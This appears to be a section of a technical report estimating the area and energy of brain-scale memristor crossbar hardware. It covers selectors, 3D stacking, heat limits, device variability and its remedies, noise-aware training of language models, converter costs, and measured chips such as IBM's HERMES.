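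A selector is a smaller alternative to a transistor. It has two terminals, fits between the wires with the memristor, and conducts well only above a certain voltage. Some memristors limit detours without a selector. Pi and colleagues' cells conduct about 1,000 times better in one direction than in the other, and any detour has to pass through at least one cell backward. Selectors complicate computing because their current is not proportional to voltage, so the circuit usually has to feed in each number as a series of on-off pulses. Selectors also pass less current as they shrink, but a memristor's filament still needs almost as much current to switch.

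### Stacking layers

Stacking N crossbars reduces the chip area per cell to 4F²/N. In a horizontal stack, manufacturers build flat crossbars on top of one another. Every layer needs its own patterning steps, and Zhao and colleagues explain that alignment errors and surface unevenness accumulate as the stack grows.

A vertical stack needs far fewer patterning steps. The manufacturer deposits alternating sheets of metal and insulator, etches holes through all of them at once, coats the walls of each hole with the switching material and fills the middle with metal. A memristor forms wherever this metal pillar passes through a metal sheet. 3D flash memory uses the same approach.

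Bridarolli and colleagues made vertical arrays with three pillars and three metal sheets and used them to multiply vectors by 3 × 3 matrices with an average error of about 7.5%. The holes for the pillars were 5 to 10 micrometers across, so the experiment demonstrates computing in a vertical stack but not high density. They expect that arrays as large as those in 3D flash may need selectors.

Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, have made much smaller vertical cells, measuring 40 by 40 nanometers and stacked in eight layers, with resistances in the megohms. These are bulk-switching devices, in which the resistance of the whole film changes and no filament forms. The group assembled the stacks into a 1-kilobyte array without selectors, and a learning algorithm running on it reached about 90% accuracy, close to that of ordinary software. Maruccia writes in *RRAM hasn't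 delivered yet* that each cell can hold any of 64 values, but that the group still has to improve how long the cells keep their values and how stable they are at high temperatures.

If such cells were spaced 80 nanometers apart in both directions, eight layers would hold 1.25 billion of them per square millimeter. That is less than a fifth of Pi and colleagues' density, but at 6 bits per cell the stack would store slightly more information. The spacing is an assumption, and the kilobyte example holds only 8,192 bits. *First Implementation of Monolithic Integrated Cim* (2025) describes a larger example, a chip that combines a megabit of eight-layer vertical memory with computing circuits. The chip performs 204.8 billion operations per second per square millimeter. At that rate, the middle target's 10^15 operations per second would need only about 50 square centimeters, so the area of a brain-scale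 machine depends much more on storage than on speed.

Another approach is to move the transistors off the silicon surface. In 2025, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT worked with the chipmaker SkyWater to build silicon transistors, resistive memory and carbon-nanotube transistors in successive layers of one chip. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports that the upper layers were made at no more than 415 °C, which is cool enough not to damage the circuits below. The Cambridge interface-switching device needs about 700 °C.

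The SkyWater chip has four times the read bandwidth and computing throughput of a flat design with the same area. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* reports that simulated versions with more layers were up to 12 times better than flat chips. These are gains in speed, and the chip's computing circuits are digital. Its 90- and 130-nanometer technology is so coarse that even an ideal 4F² cell at 90 nanometers would take up 225 times the area of Pi and colleagues' cell. The chip matters for density because it shows that a commercial factory can put transistors above the silicon, where they don't take space from other circuits.

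### Heat in a stack

Adding layers to a chip increases the heat it gives off but not the surface through which it cools. In *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence*, Boahen (2022) derives that if wires fill most of the space and use most of the energy, the heat from a three-dimensional chip with M neurons grows as M^1.5, while its surface grows only as M. To keep the temperature steady, the fraction of neurons that send a signal during each inference must fall as 1/√M. With 100 times as many neurons, the fraction active could be only a tenth as large.

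The limit is therefore on activity as much as on the number of layers. Suppose a chip can shed 1 watt per square millimeter, slightly more than a modern data-center GPU gives off. One layer at Pi and colleagues' density, with 4-femtojoule reads, uses 28 microjoules per square millimeter each time the machine reads every cell once. The result depends enormously on how often that happens:

| Activity of each cell | Heat per layer, per mm² | Layers within 1 W/mm² |
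|---|---|---|
| One read every 10 nanoseconds | 2,800 W | none |
| 5,000 reads per second (high target) | 0.14 W | 7 |
| 5 reads per second (middle target) | 0.00014 W | 7,200 |
| One 6-picojoule write per second | 0.04 W | 24 |

At the middle target's level of activity, heat from the memristors would not limit the height of any stack that manufacturers could plausibly build, although the converters would add heat too. Heat would limit a machine that learns continually with filament devices to far fewer layers.

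Resistive memory also retains data less well above 100 °C, according to *H3DFact* (2024), which simulated the heat in its own three-layer design and found that the design stayed cool enough. The formula for crossing an energy barrier implies that a cell that keeps its state for ten years at room temperature would lose it within hours at 100 °C. Layers of a material that conducts heat well, such as aluminum nitride, can help cool the cells. Zhao and colleagues cite work suggesting that heat becomes the main reliability problem for cells below 10 nanometers.

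### Comparison with commercial memory

Commercial resistive memory is far less dense than the laboratory record, because nearly all of it is flat and has a transistor in each cell. In Zhao and colleagues' survey of flat designs, which includes chips from TSMC and Intel, every entry is below 60 megabits per square millimeter. Pi and colleagues' crossbar would store over 100 times as much as any of them in the same area.

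3D flash is harder to beat on density. Pi and colleagues described their crossbar as ten times denser than the 64-layer flash of the time. But Zhao and colleagues cite a 2019 study that put 3D flash at 4.3 gigabits per square millimeter, which would make the crossbar only 1.6 times denser. Flash has since overtaken the crossbar in bits per square millimeter. In 2024 Samsung presented a 280-layer chip that stores 28.5 gigabits per square millimeter. At four bits per cell, that is about 7 billion cells per square millimeter, the same as the 2-nanometer crossbar, and Samsung's figure covers a complete memory chip. But flash cells are connected in long chains, and an ordinary flash chip reads only one cell in each chain at a time, so it can't use all its stored weights at once as a crossbar can.

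## How device variability changes the estimate

A memristor rarely ends up with exactly the intended conductance, and its conductance also fluctuates between reads and shifts over months. These errors limit how many bits a device can store. A designer can recover the lost bits by using more devices, more energy or special training for the network, so an estimate that assumes one perfect memristor per weight is too low.

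### Kinds of error and their sizes

Neighboring cells respond differently to the same pulse because manufacturing leaves them with different defects. The shape of the filament varies in filament cells, and the size and shape of the crystal grains vary in phase-change cells, according to *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026). The same cell also responds differently from one write to the next, for much the same reasons. *Accelerating Hybrid XOR-CNF Boolean Satisfiability Problems Natively with In-Memory Computing* (2025) contrasts this with differences between the readout circuits, which stay fixed after manufacturing. A single calibration can therefore correct the circuits but not the memristors, whose errors change with every write.

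Inference accuracy depends on the error that remains after a circuit has checked and adjusted each cell. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) identify this write error as the largest source of noise in IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a formula fitted to measurements from that chip. In this formula, the error's standard deviation, as a percentage of the largest weight in a column, is 1.4% for a weight of zero, about 5% for a weight half the largest, and about 12% for the largest weight.

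Read noise is the variation between repeated reads of a cell that has not been rewritten. Part of it is thermal noise, and another part arises when defects near the conducting path trap and release electrons, making the current jump between levels. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) calls this second part random telegraph noise and models its relative size in hafnium oxide cells as a function of the stored conductance.

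The best recent read-noise figures are far lower than those of ordinary arrays. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) tabulates data from 3,000 molecular devices whose conductance runs from 200 nanosiemens to 5.9 millisiemens. Their noise is 27 to 81 nanosiemens, or at most 0.0014% of the range. However, reading a device at the highest conductance for 10 nanoseconds at 0.2 volts would take 2.4 picojoules, 60 times the middle target's allowance of 40 femtojoules. Even if the average conductance were 2% of the maximum, the average read would still take 47 femtojoules.

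Drift works differently in different materials. In a phase-change cell, the disordered region slowly becomes less conductive, and the conductance follows

**G(t) = G₀ · (t / t₀)^−ν**

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ and ν is the drift coefficient. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, describe an IBM cell with a thin carbon film that carries current past the disordered region. The median coefficient in one version of the cell was 0.006, so a cell would lose about 10% of its conductance between one second and one year after writing. With a coefficient 20 times as large, it would lose almost 90%.

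Temperature also changes the stored value. Syed and colleagues measured an energy barrier to conduction of 0.29 electronvolts in the disordered material and about 0.10 in cells with the carbon film. Warming a chip from 25 to 35 °C would raise the conductance of a fully off cell by about 44% without the film and 13% with it.

*VeRA+* (2026) models drift in oxide cells as an average conductance change of 0.089 · log(t) microsiemens after t seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.042 · log(t) + 0.41. If the logarithm is natural, the standard deviation grows from 0.4 microsiemens after a second to 0.9 after a day and 1.1 after a year. In a cell with a range of 40 microsiemens, it rises from 1% of the range to nearly 3% over that year.

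Finally, repeated switching can narrow the gap between an oxide cell's high and low resistance until the cell gets stuck in one state. *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory* (2025) explains that reading also stresses cells, much as a weak write would, and gradually pushes those in the high-resistance state toward low resistance.

### From spread to bits

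Suppose a device's error has a standard deviation σ, and a designer places the stored levels six standard deviations apart. The number of levels is then

**levels = 1 + range / (6σ)**

rounded down, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the result.

| Standard deviation, as a share of the range | Levels | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065% | about 256 | 8 |
| 0.5% | 34 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 17 | 4.1 |
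| 2% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 4 | 2 |

With the threshold halfway between two levels, a circuit misreads a cell whose value is off by more than three standard deviations, which happens about once in 370 times. Trejo Pizzo's rate of one error in a billion would require six standard deviations between a level and the threshold, so 12 between levels.

By this rule, the oxide cells in *VeRA+* hold about 4 bits one second after writing, 3 bits after a day and slightly less after a year, even if a circuit corrects for the average drift.

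Published bit counts often use a looser rule. In *High-Precision Close-to-Analog Programming of PCM Cells*, Antolini, Lico and colleagues (2026) define effective bits as the base-2 logarithm of the range divided by σ rather than 6σ. A spread of 1% then counts as 6.6 bits instead of 4.1. Subtracting about 2.6 bits from these figures makes them comparable with those that use the stricter rule.

Separate levels matter less in a neural network, because the circuit reads only the sum of many weights. If the inputs and weights have mixed signs, both the sum and its error grow as the square root of the column's length. The relative error of the output is therefore about

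**typical error of a weight / typical size of a weight**

and a longer column does nothing to average it out. Suppose the error is 3% of the largest weight and a typical weight is 20% of the largest. The output is then off by about 15%. This is a severe error, and it explains why arrays deliver fewer bits than the best figures for single devices suggest. Syed and colleagues report that current systems typically reach 3 to 4 effective bits. Their own array reached more than 5 for complete matrix products, but it had only 10 rows and 8 columns.

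### What each remedy costs

In write-and-verify, a circuit applies a pulse, reads the cell, and repeats until the conductance is close enough to the target. Syed and colleagues used this method to set cells to 18 different targets within 2%. The precision depends on how well the circuit measures the cell. According to *HARP* (2026), most of the uncertainty in one 40-nanometer oxide array came from the amplifier and converter.

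Antolini and colleagues read individual cells on a phase-change chip of about four million cells. Each converter covers the current of a whole column, so a single cell uses only about 1/128 of the converter's range and one read resolves 3 bits. The team read each cell repeatedly and added up the results. This gives finer resolution because the cell's noise spreads the readings over several neighboring steps of the converter, so their average can lie between steps.

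With 16 reads per check, they wrote a layer of a small language model at 7.56 effective bits. With 2,400 reads, they reached 10.5 bits on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Under the six-standard-deviation rule, these come to about 5 and 8 bits. They report that the 2,400 reads added 6.1% to programming time and 3.5% to programming energy, because their chip spends far longer setting up the write circuit than reading. At 4 femtojoules each, the reads would use about 10 picojoules in the memristor, less than two of the 6-picojoule write pulses typical of filament devices. A machine that only runs a trained network would use this energy only once, when its weights are written.

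Averaging several devices takes many more devices and much more energy. If K devices with independent errors store the same weight, the error of their average is smaller by a factor of √K. Reducing the spread from 1% to the 0.065% needed for 8 bits, a factor of about 15.3, therefore takes about 15.3², or 230, devices per weight. Their currents add on the same column, so the circuit needs no extra conversions, but they use 230 times the read energy. At 4 femtojoules per device, each multiplication would take 0.9 picojoules. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors the devices share, such as those caused by temperature.

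A designer can instead split an 8-bit weight between two 4-bit cells, one for the upper four bits and one for the lower four. The crossbar reads them on separate columns, and a digital circuit multiplies the upper result by 16 and adds the lower one. This takes two devices instead of 230 but doubles the number of analog-to-digital conversions.

Multiplying the upper cell's value by 16 also multiplies its error by 16. If that cell has a spread of 1% of its range, the combined weight has a spread of about 0.94%, hardly better than a single cell. Reading each cell separately and rounding it to the nearest level would remove the error, but a crossbar adds the cells' currents before they can be rounded. Programmers can instead write the upper cell first, measure its error, and choose the lower cell's value to cancel it. If the lower cell has enough spare range, this reduces the spread to about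 0.06%, which is enough for 8 bits, but any later drift in the upper cell brings the error back.

Using a pair of devices for each signed weight also helps a little. Subtracting one current from the other doubles the range, while independent errors grow only by a factor of √2, so a pair with 1% errors can hold 24 levels instead of 17. If every oxide cell drifts upward by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the drift. Phase-change cells instead lose the same percentage of their conductance, so the difference between them shrinks by that percentage too.

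A circuit can correct that kind of drift by tracking a few reference cells and multiplying each output by a common factor. Antolini and colleagues tested their chip after a day and again after heating it to 120 °C. Without the correction, accuracy dropped so far that precise writing gave no lasting benefit. With it, using 2,400 reads per check instead of one improved accuracy by 4.8% after a day and 9.7% after the heating. A common factor cannot correct differences in drift between cells. If two cells have drift coefficients of 0.005 and 0.007, they will be about 3.5% apart after a year.

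Rewriting the cells removes those differences too. At 12 pulses of 6 picojoules each, refreshing 10^14 weights once a day would use an average of 0.08 watts. In a 1,000 × 1,000 array without transistors or selectors, the half-voltage scheme wastes about 500 times as much energy as the write itself, which raises the average to roughly 42 watts, twice the brain's power. Refreshing once a month would lower it to 1.4 watts.

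Stuck cells require spare columns. If one cell in a thousand is stuck, about 23% of 256-cell columns contain at least one stuck cell. Replacing them all takes 29% more columns, because some of the spares also have stuck cells. When a pair of devices stores a weight as the difference between them, a spare can sometimes be avoided by setting the working device to give the right difference, if the value needed is within its range.

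| Remedy | Devices per weight | Read energy | Time and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-and-verify | 1 | 1× | Repeated pulses and reads, once per write |
| Averaging to reach 8 bits from a 1% spread | 230 | 230× | Longer columns or more of them |
| Splitting over two cells | 2 | 2× | An extra conversion and a digital addition |
| Signed pair | 2 | up to 2× | A subtraction |
| Reference cells | slightly over 1 | about 1× | One digital multiplication per output |
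| Spare columns, 0.1% of cells stuck | 1.3 | 1× | Testing, and a record of the faults |

### What training can absorb

A network can also learn to tolerate errors. Büchel and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zürich adapted two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to reproduce the original's predictions on simulated hardware. The simulation rounded inputs and outputs to 8 bits and added random errors to the weights, typically 2 to 3% of the largest weight in each column. They also clipped the largest weights after every training step.

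Clipping helped more than the added noise did. Capping the largest weights lets the rest use more of the conductance range. If the typical weight rises from 20% to 33% of the maximum, an error equal to 3% of the maximum falls from 15% of the typical weight to 9%.

They then tested the models with simulated write errors based on the 64-core chip. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, in percent.

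| | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no errors | 70.03 | 45.49 |
| Original model, write errors | 62.02 | 35.68 |
| Adapted model, no write errors | 68.44 | 43.22 |
| Adapted model, write errors | 66.22 | 40.91 |
| Model trained for 4-bit digital weights | 65.70 | 40.24 |

Training recovered about half of the loss, and the result matches a 4-bit digital model. Losses were larger than average on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, write errors lowered Phi-3-mini's score from 79.9% to 58.5%, while the adapted version scored 71.4%. With these errors, the original Phi-3-mini also refused 73% of harmful requests, down from 82%, while the adapted version refused 81%.

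Adapting Phi-3-mini took 96 older GPUs about 230 hours. Adapting a network of 10^14 weights, all used for every token, on 20 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the number used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra. At 4 picojoules per operation, that is about 13 gigawatt-hours, as much as a 20-watt machine would use in 76,000 years. Using that much energy makes sense only if a great many machines run the same network.

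In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) kept the stored weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones, which improved results on models with up to 8 billion weights. Noise tolerance also depends on the type of network. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several rounds instead of committing to one token at a time. In tests partly run on 16 analog flash chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as ordinary language models. Averaging K devices per weight reduces error only by a factor of √K, so an ordinary model would need 2 to 9 devices per weight to match that tolerance, although the diffusion models' extra rounds also use energy.

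Another option is to keep the most sensitive weights on digital hardware. Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, found that certain parts of a language model's attention layers, which relate each word to the others, are the most sensitive to analog noise. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* applies this idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks, or "experts", and use only a few for each token. The study first puts the parts that handle every token on a GPU, then adds the experts whose neurons have the largest weights. In its theory, which was worked out for a much simpler network, experts that specialize in common tokens develop larger weights and so have larger write errors.

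The table shows simulated results for OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights.

| Share of weights on the GPU | Tokens per joule | Accuracy, normal write errors | Accuracy, 2.5 times the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,949 | 61.05% | 49.74% |
| 5.4% (parts used for every token) | 124 | 62.02% | 56.71% |
| 17% (plus an eighth of the experts) | 62 | 62.38% | 58.60% |
| 28.7% (plus a quarter of the experts) | 36 | 62.50% | 59.60% |
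| All | 10.6 | 63.17% | 63.17% |

At normal error levels, moving 5.4% of the weights to the GPU recovers one percentage point of accuracy, almost half of what was lost, but the model then uses 193 times as much energy per token. The GPU uses so much more energy than the crossbars that it accounts for nearly the whole total, despite its small share of the weights. The mixed system is also faster, producing 49,781 tokens a second compared with 768 for the crossbars alone, but with normal errors the accuracy gain is small for such a large increase in energy.

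Researchers disagree about which errors matter most. IBM's earlier *Hardware aware training for large scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* found that noise on inputs and outputs hurt accuracy more than noise on weights. In OLMoE, using 8-bit converters for the experts lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points after calibration, and errors in writing the weights lowered it more. The OLMoE result is newer and more relevant to a machine built to run large language models.

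### When drift and noise are useful

Some designers use these imperfections as part of the computation. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), published in July by Yang Yuchao's team at Peking University and its partners, describes a chip that uses drift to compute. The chip combines a neural network with differential equations and can, for example, reconstruct the folded surface of a brain.

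A computer solves such equations in steps that must be small enough to give accurate results but large enough to finish in a reasonable time, so a conventional circuit keeps estimating the error and adjusting the step size. Diao (2026), in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世*, explains that the new chip stores the step size as the conductance of a phase-change cell. For a time after a write, the conductance drifts predictably, and the chip uses this drift to search for a suitable step size.

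One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The chip is 3.8 to 36 times faster than the best specialized hardware and uses 12 to 25 times less power. The figure of 478 in the headline of Chik's (2026) *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* is the top of a range that starts at 50. The comparison is with the A100, a GPU from 2020, and combines measurements with simulations. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) is more misleading, because the result concerns the delay in one kind of calculation. The chip's memory arrays cover only 0.28 square millimeters, far too little for brain-scale storage.

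Random noise can also be useful. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that gets part of its randomness from fluctuations in its cells (*Resistive memory-based neural differential equation solver for score-based diffusion model*). Such designs can remove the need for a random-number generator or a control circuit, but they don't make stored weights more accurate. The Peking University chip also stores its network's weights in phase-change cells, where drift still causes errors. An estimate for a machine that mostly stores weights should therefore not count useful noise as a saving.

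### Correction factors for area and energy

The middle target needs 5 bits per weight, or 32 levels. For adjacent levels to be six standard deviations apart, the standard deviation must be at most 0.54% of the range. A signed pair of devices that each have a 1% standard deviation has a standard deviation of 0.71% of the pair's range, so each weight needs two pairs, or four devices. If each device has a 2% standard deviation, each weight needs seven pairs, or 14 devices. The factors below multiply the area and read energy of a single ideal memristor.

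| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of one device | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Signed pairs per weight | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Extra columns for stuck cells | none | none | 29% |
| **Area factor** | **2** | **4** | **18** |
| **Read-energy factor** | **2** | **4** | **14** |

Antolini and colleagues' chip supports the low case, since it stored at least 5 bits in each pair just after writing. The high case is closer to the oxide cells in *VeRA+* after a day of uncorrected drift. The middle case is the best default for a machine that corrects drift and gets an occasional refresh. Training models to work with fewer bits could reduce the factors, as the 4-bit performance of Büchel and colleagues' models suggests.

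At 4 femtojoules per read, each multiplication uses 16 femtojoules with the middle factor, well within the allowance of 40. With the high factor, it uses 56, which exceeds the allowance even before counting the converters' energy.

These factors assume that every weight stays in the crossbars. If about 5% of the weights stay on GPUs instead, the OLMoE results suggest multiplying the energy of the whole analog system by roughly 190. For a machine designed as a single system, 190 is an upper estimate, because digital circuits placed beside the crossbars would use much less energy than a GPU that fetches its weights from separate memory.

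## Energy and area of complete memristor chips

With the middle correction factor, the memristors use 16 femtojoules for each multiplication, but complete chips use far more. IBM's 64-core phase-change chip, HERMES, uses about 200 to 800 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate in its arrays and converters, and over 3,000 including the digital processing that follows. The converters and digital circuits also take up most of the chip's area.

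### One multiplication through the HERMES chip

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, describe the chip in enough detail to follow a multiplication from start to finish. In one example, a layer of an image-recognition network has 2,016 inputs and 224 outputs. That is too many inputs for one 256 × 256 array, so the layer is split across eight cores, each taking 252 inputs.

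1. **Input.** A circuit turns each 8-bit input into a voltage pulse whose length, up to 127 nanoseconds, represents the number.
2. **Array.** The pulses drive currents through the memristors, four per weight, and the currents add up along each output line.
3. **Output conversion.** Each output line has its own converter. The current drives an oscillator, and a counter records the oscillations as a 12-bit number.
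4. **Digital processing.** A unit beside the array corrects the converter's known errors, rescales the result in 16-bit arithmetic and rounds it to 8 bits.
5. **Transfer.** The core sends its results over a link to another core, which adds them to its own. The layer's output is complete once the chip has combined the results of all eight cores.

In its high-precision mode, the chip repeats the first three steps four times, once for each combination of positive and negative inputs and weights. The team used this mode for all its accuracy tests. The table gives the area per weight and this layer's energy per multiply-accumulate in this mode.

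| Part of the chip | Area per weight | Energy per multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Memristor arrays | 3.9 µm² | at most about 0.04 pJ |
| Input circuits and output converters | 5.8 µm² | about 1.1 pJ |
| Digital processing, links and write circuits in the cores | 11.6 µm² | 2.2 pJ |
| Rest of the chip | 13.1 µm² | counted in the row above |
| **Total** | **34 µm²** | **3.3 pJ** |

The split between the first two areas comes from *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (Gao and Yang, 2026), which puts the crossbar at 40% of the analog area in a design based on HERMES. The memristors' energy is an upper estimate, based on the most current each converter can accept, about 100 microamperes. At 0.2 volts, a line of 252 weights uses at most 2.5 picojoules per pulse, or 10 femtojoules per weight, so four pulses use at most 40 femtojoules per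 weight.

Digital processing also takes most of the time. The analog steps take 0.52 of the layer's 1.52 microseconds. The digital unit accepts one result per clock cycle, so 256 results take 0.64 microseconds at 400 megahertz. Le Gallo and colleagues expect that simpler 8-bit arithmetic would let it process several results at once. The chip's faster mode needs one pulse per input, which reduces the analog energy from 1.15 to 0.29 picojoules but the total only from 3.3 to 2.1 picojoules.

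The figure of 3.3 picojoules excludes the energy used by a separate chip on the test board, which carried the results from each layer to the next. Even without that energy, it is more than 80 times the 40 femtojoules allowed by the middle target.

### Converter energy and array size

An array with n rows and m columns performs n × m multiplications but needs only n input conversions and m output conversions. The converters therefore add

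**E_in / m + E_out / n**

to each multiply-accumulate, where E_in and E_out are the energies of one input and one output conversion. A 256-picojoule output conversion costs 1 picojoule per weight on a 256-row column and a quarter of that on a 1,024-row column.

This saving assumes that the longer column doesn't need a more precise converter. An extra output bit adds more work in some types of converter than in others. The oxide-memristor chip NeuRRAM, described in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022), finds each output by binary search. It compares a stored charge with a threshold, adds or subtracts a fixed amount, then halves that amount and compares again, so each extra bit takes one more step. In a counting converter like HERMES's, each extra bit doubles the number of oscillations to count. When noise limits a converter's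 precision, each extra bit quadruples the energy.

Doubling the rows in a column can require one more output bit if all the terms are positive, or half a bit more if their signs are mixed. The table shows the factor by which doubling changes the output converter's energy per weight, starting from 8 bits, where 1 means no change.

| Extra output bits | Binary search | Counting | Noise-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
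| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half a bit (mixed signs) | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1 |
| One bit (all terms positive) | 0.56 | 1 | 2 |

Larger arrays thus save converter energy unless noise is already the limit and the network needs full-precision outputs. In that case, they save none and may use more.

Higher input precision also requires more samples. NeuRRAM feeds in each number one bit at a time and repeats each bit in proportion to its place value, so three bits take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 samples and seven bits would take 127. For longer inputs, the chip splits the number in two, multiplies each part separately and combines the results digitally. Splitting seven bits into four and three reduces the total to 22 samples but requires a second output conversion.

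### What stops arrays from growing

Long columns lose voltage along their wires and can also produce more current than their converters can handle. If all 256 weights on a HERMES line were at 100 kilohms, the low end of its memristors' range, 0.2 volts would drive 512 microamperes into a converter built for about 100. For some layers, Le Gallo and colleagues therefore had to use only part of the available conductance range, which makes the weights less precise.

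Conventional designs turn on only a fraction of the rows at a time to limit the current, use large transistors to absorb it, and share one converter among several columns to save space. Wan and colleagues' NeuRRAM chip avoids this by measuring voltage instead of current. It leaves the output line disconnected until its voltage settles at an average of the input voltages, weighted by the conductances. All 256 rows can then work at once, and the chip multiplies the result by a stored factor to turn the average back into a sum. However, errors were larger when three NeuRRAM cores processed parts of one layer at the same time than when they took turns.

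Large arrays also waste space if the network's layers don't fill them. HERMES needed 40 cores, with room for 2.6 million weights, to store an image-recognition network with 1.87 million. The problem is worse for depthwise convolution, a common operation in small vision networks that applies a separate 3 × 3 filter to each channel of an image. In an ordinary crossbar, 28 such filters would take up 252 rows and 28 columns, but each column would use only nine of its cells, or under 4%.

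Smaller arrays have the opposite problem, because designers must split large layers between them. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CADC*, point out that the chip then has to store, move and add many partial sums. The HERMES layer with 224 outputs covers eight cores, so it needs 1,792 output conversions, whereas one array with 2,016 rows would need 224.

### Sending signals across a large network

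In a machine that copies the brain's irregular connections, communication could use more energy than this. *The Impact of On-chip Communication on Memory Technologies for Neuromorphic Systems* (Moradi and Manohar, 2018) argues that better memory devices alone can't do much to reduce the power of large brain-like systems, because communication uses so much of it. Brain-like chips usually send a spike as a small packet of data with an address. If any neuron may connect to any other, the machine must store an address for every synapse. For a million neurons with 10,000 synapses each, the addresses take about 39 gigabytes.

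By the same formula, a network with 10^14 synapses needs 47 bits of address per synapse, over nine times the 5 bits that the middle target allows for the weight. A crossbar doesn't store these addresses for connections within the array, because the input and output that a weight connects are set by its position. It still needs addresses, or fixed links, for signals between arrays. The brain's mostly local connections would help, since most signals would stay within a small group of arrays.

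A network needs more communication capacity if it depends on exactly when spikes arrive. Moradi and Manohar consider a million neurons that each fire ten times a second. On average, 5 million spikes per second must travel between two halves of the network. Delivering them to within 0.1 milliseconds requires a capacity of about 50 billion spikes per second if all the neurons in one half fire together. Relaxing the precision to 1 millisecond cuts this requirement tenfold. The calculation is close to a worst case because it assumes that every spike crosses between the halves.

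### Measured chips

The table gives each chip's peak efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt, which equals trillions of operations per joule. For all but the newest chip, the figures come from a comparison by Le Gallo and colleagues, and the power is peak throughput divided by efficiency. The flash chip stores its weights in transistors rather than memristors, but computes with them in a similar way.

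| Chip | Bits: input / weight / output | Weights | Chip area | Power | TOPS/W | Area per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide memristors, 22 nm (2021) | 8 / 8 / 14 | 0.52 million | 6 mm² | 2 mW | 15.6 | 11 µm² |
| NeuRRAM, 130 nm (2022) | 4 / analog / 6 | 1.6 million | 159 mm² | 47 mW | 16 | 100 µm² |
| Flash, 40 nm (2022) | 8 / analog / 8 | 80 million | 190 mm² | 3.2 W | 5.2 | 2.4 µm² |
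| HERMES, 14 nm (2023), high precision | 8 / 3 to 4 / 8 | 4.2 million | 144 mm² | 6.5 W | 2.48 | 34 µm² |
| HERMES, fast mode | 8 / analog / 8 | 4.2 million | 144 mm² | 6.5 W | 9.76 | 34 µm² |
| SK hynix and TetraMem, 65 nm (2026) | 8 / about 4 / 8 | about 0.32 million | not given | 12 to 21 mW per processing unit | 11.9 or 21.3 | not given |

Newer manufacturing technology doesn't guarantee a smaller area per weight. The 22-nanometer chip is three times as dense as HERMES, which uses newer technology, even though it needs a separate memristor for each bit of its eight-bit weights. Chips that store weights this way can read only a few rows at once, sometimes as few as four, so they can share a small number of converters. However, HERMES performs at least 70 times as many operations per second per square millimeter as the 22-nanometer chip.

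HERMES uses about 11,000 times as much area for a weight as four ideal 4F² crossbar cells, which would take up 0.003 square micrometers if F is 14 nanometers. Katti and colleagues rank variability and low weight density as HERMES's main limits, and converter energy as secondary. The energy breakdown above partly supports this ranking, since digital processing uses about twice as much energy as the converters. But Gao and Yang cite a figure of over 60% of chip area for output converters in such designs, so the converters are one reason for the low density.

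The newest measured chip comes from the memory maker SK hynix, the startup TetraMem and the University of Southern California. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* describes its ten processing units. Nine have ordinary 256 × 256 crossbars, and the tenth has eight smaller arrays with diagonal selection lines, which let every cell hold a useful weight during depthwise convolution. Each memristor has slightly more than 2 bits of effective precision, which the chip raises to about 4 bits by using a second array to compensate for writing errors in the first.

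The chip was 80.36% accurate at detecting whether an image contains a person, the same as 4-bit software. The network had only 36,000 weights and used six of the ten units. Nobody has shown that all ten can run at once, so Tom's Hardware calls its own estimate of 2.54 trillion operations per second for the whole chip highly theoretical.

TetraMem's earlier MX100 chip has a similar layout. According to *Multi-diseases detection with memristive system on chip* (2024), it has ten 256 × 256 arrays and 1.5 megabytes of ordinary on-chip memory for programs and intermediate results. That is more than twice what its memristors could store even at 8 bits each. *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design for Hyperdimensional Computing Based on Memristive System-on-Chip* (2025) gives the array size as 248 × 256. It also describes amplifiers that turn each column's current into a voltage before conversion, a stage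 that HERMES avoids by converting the current directly.

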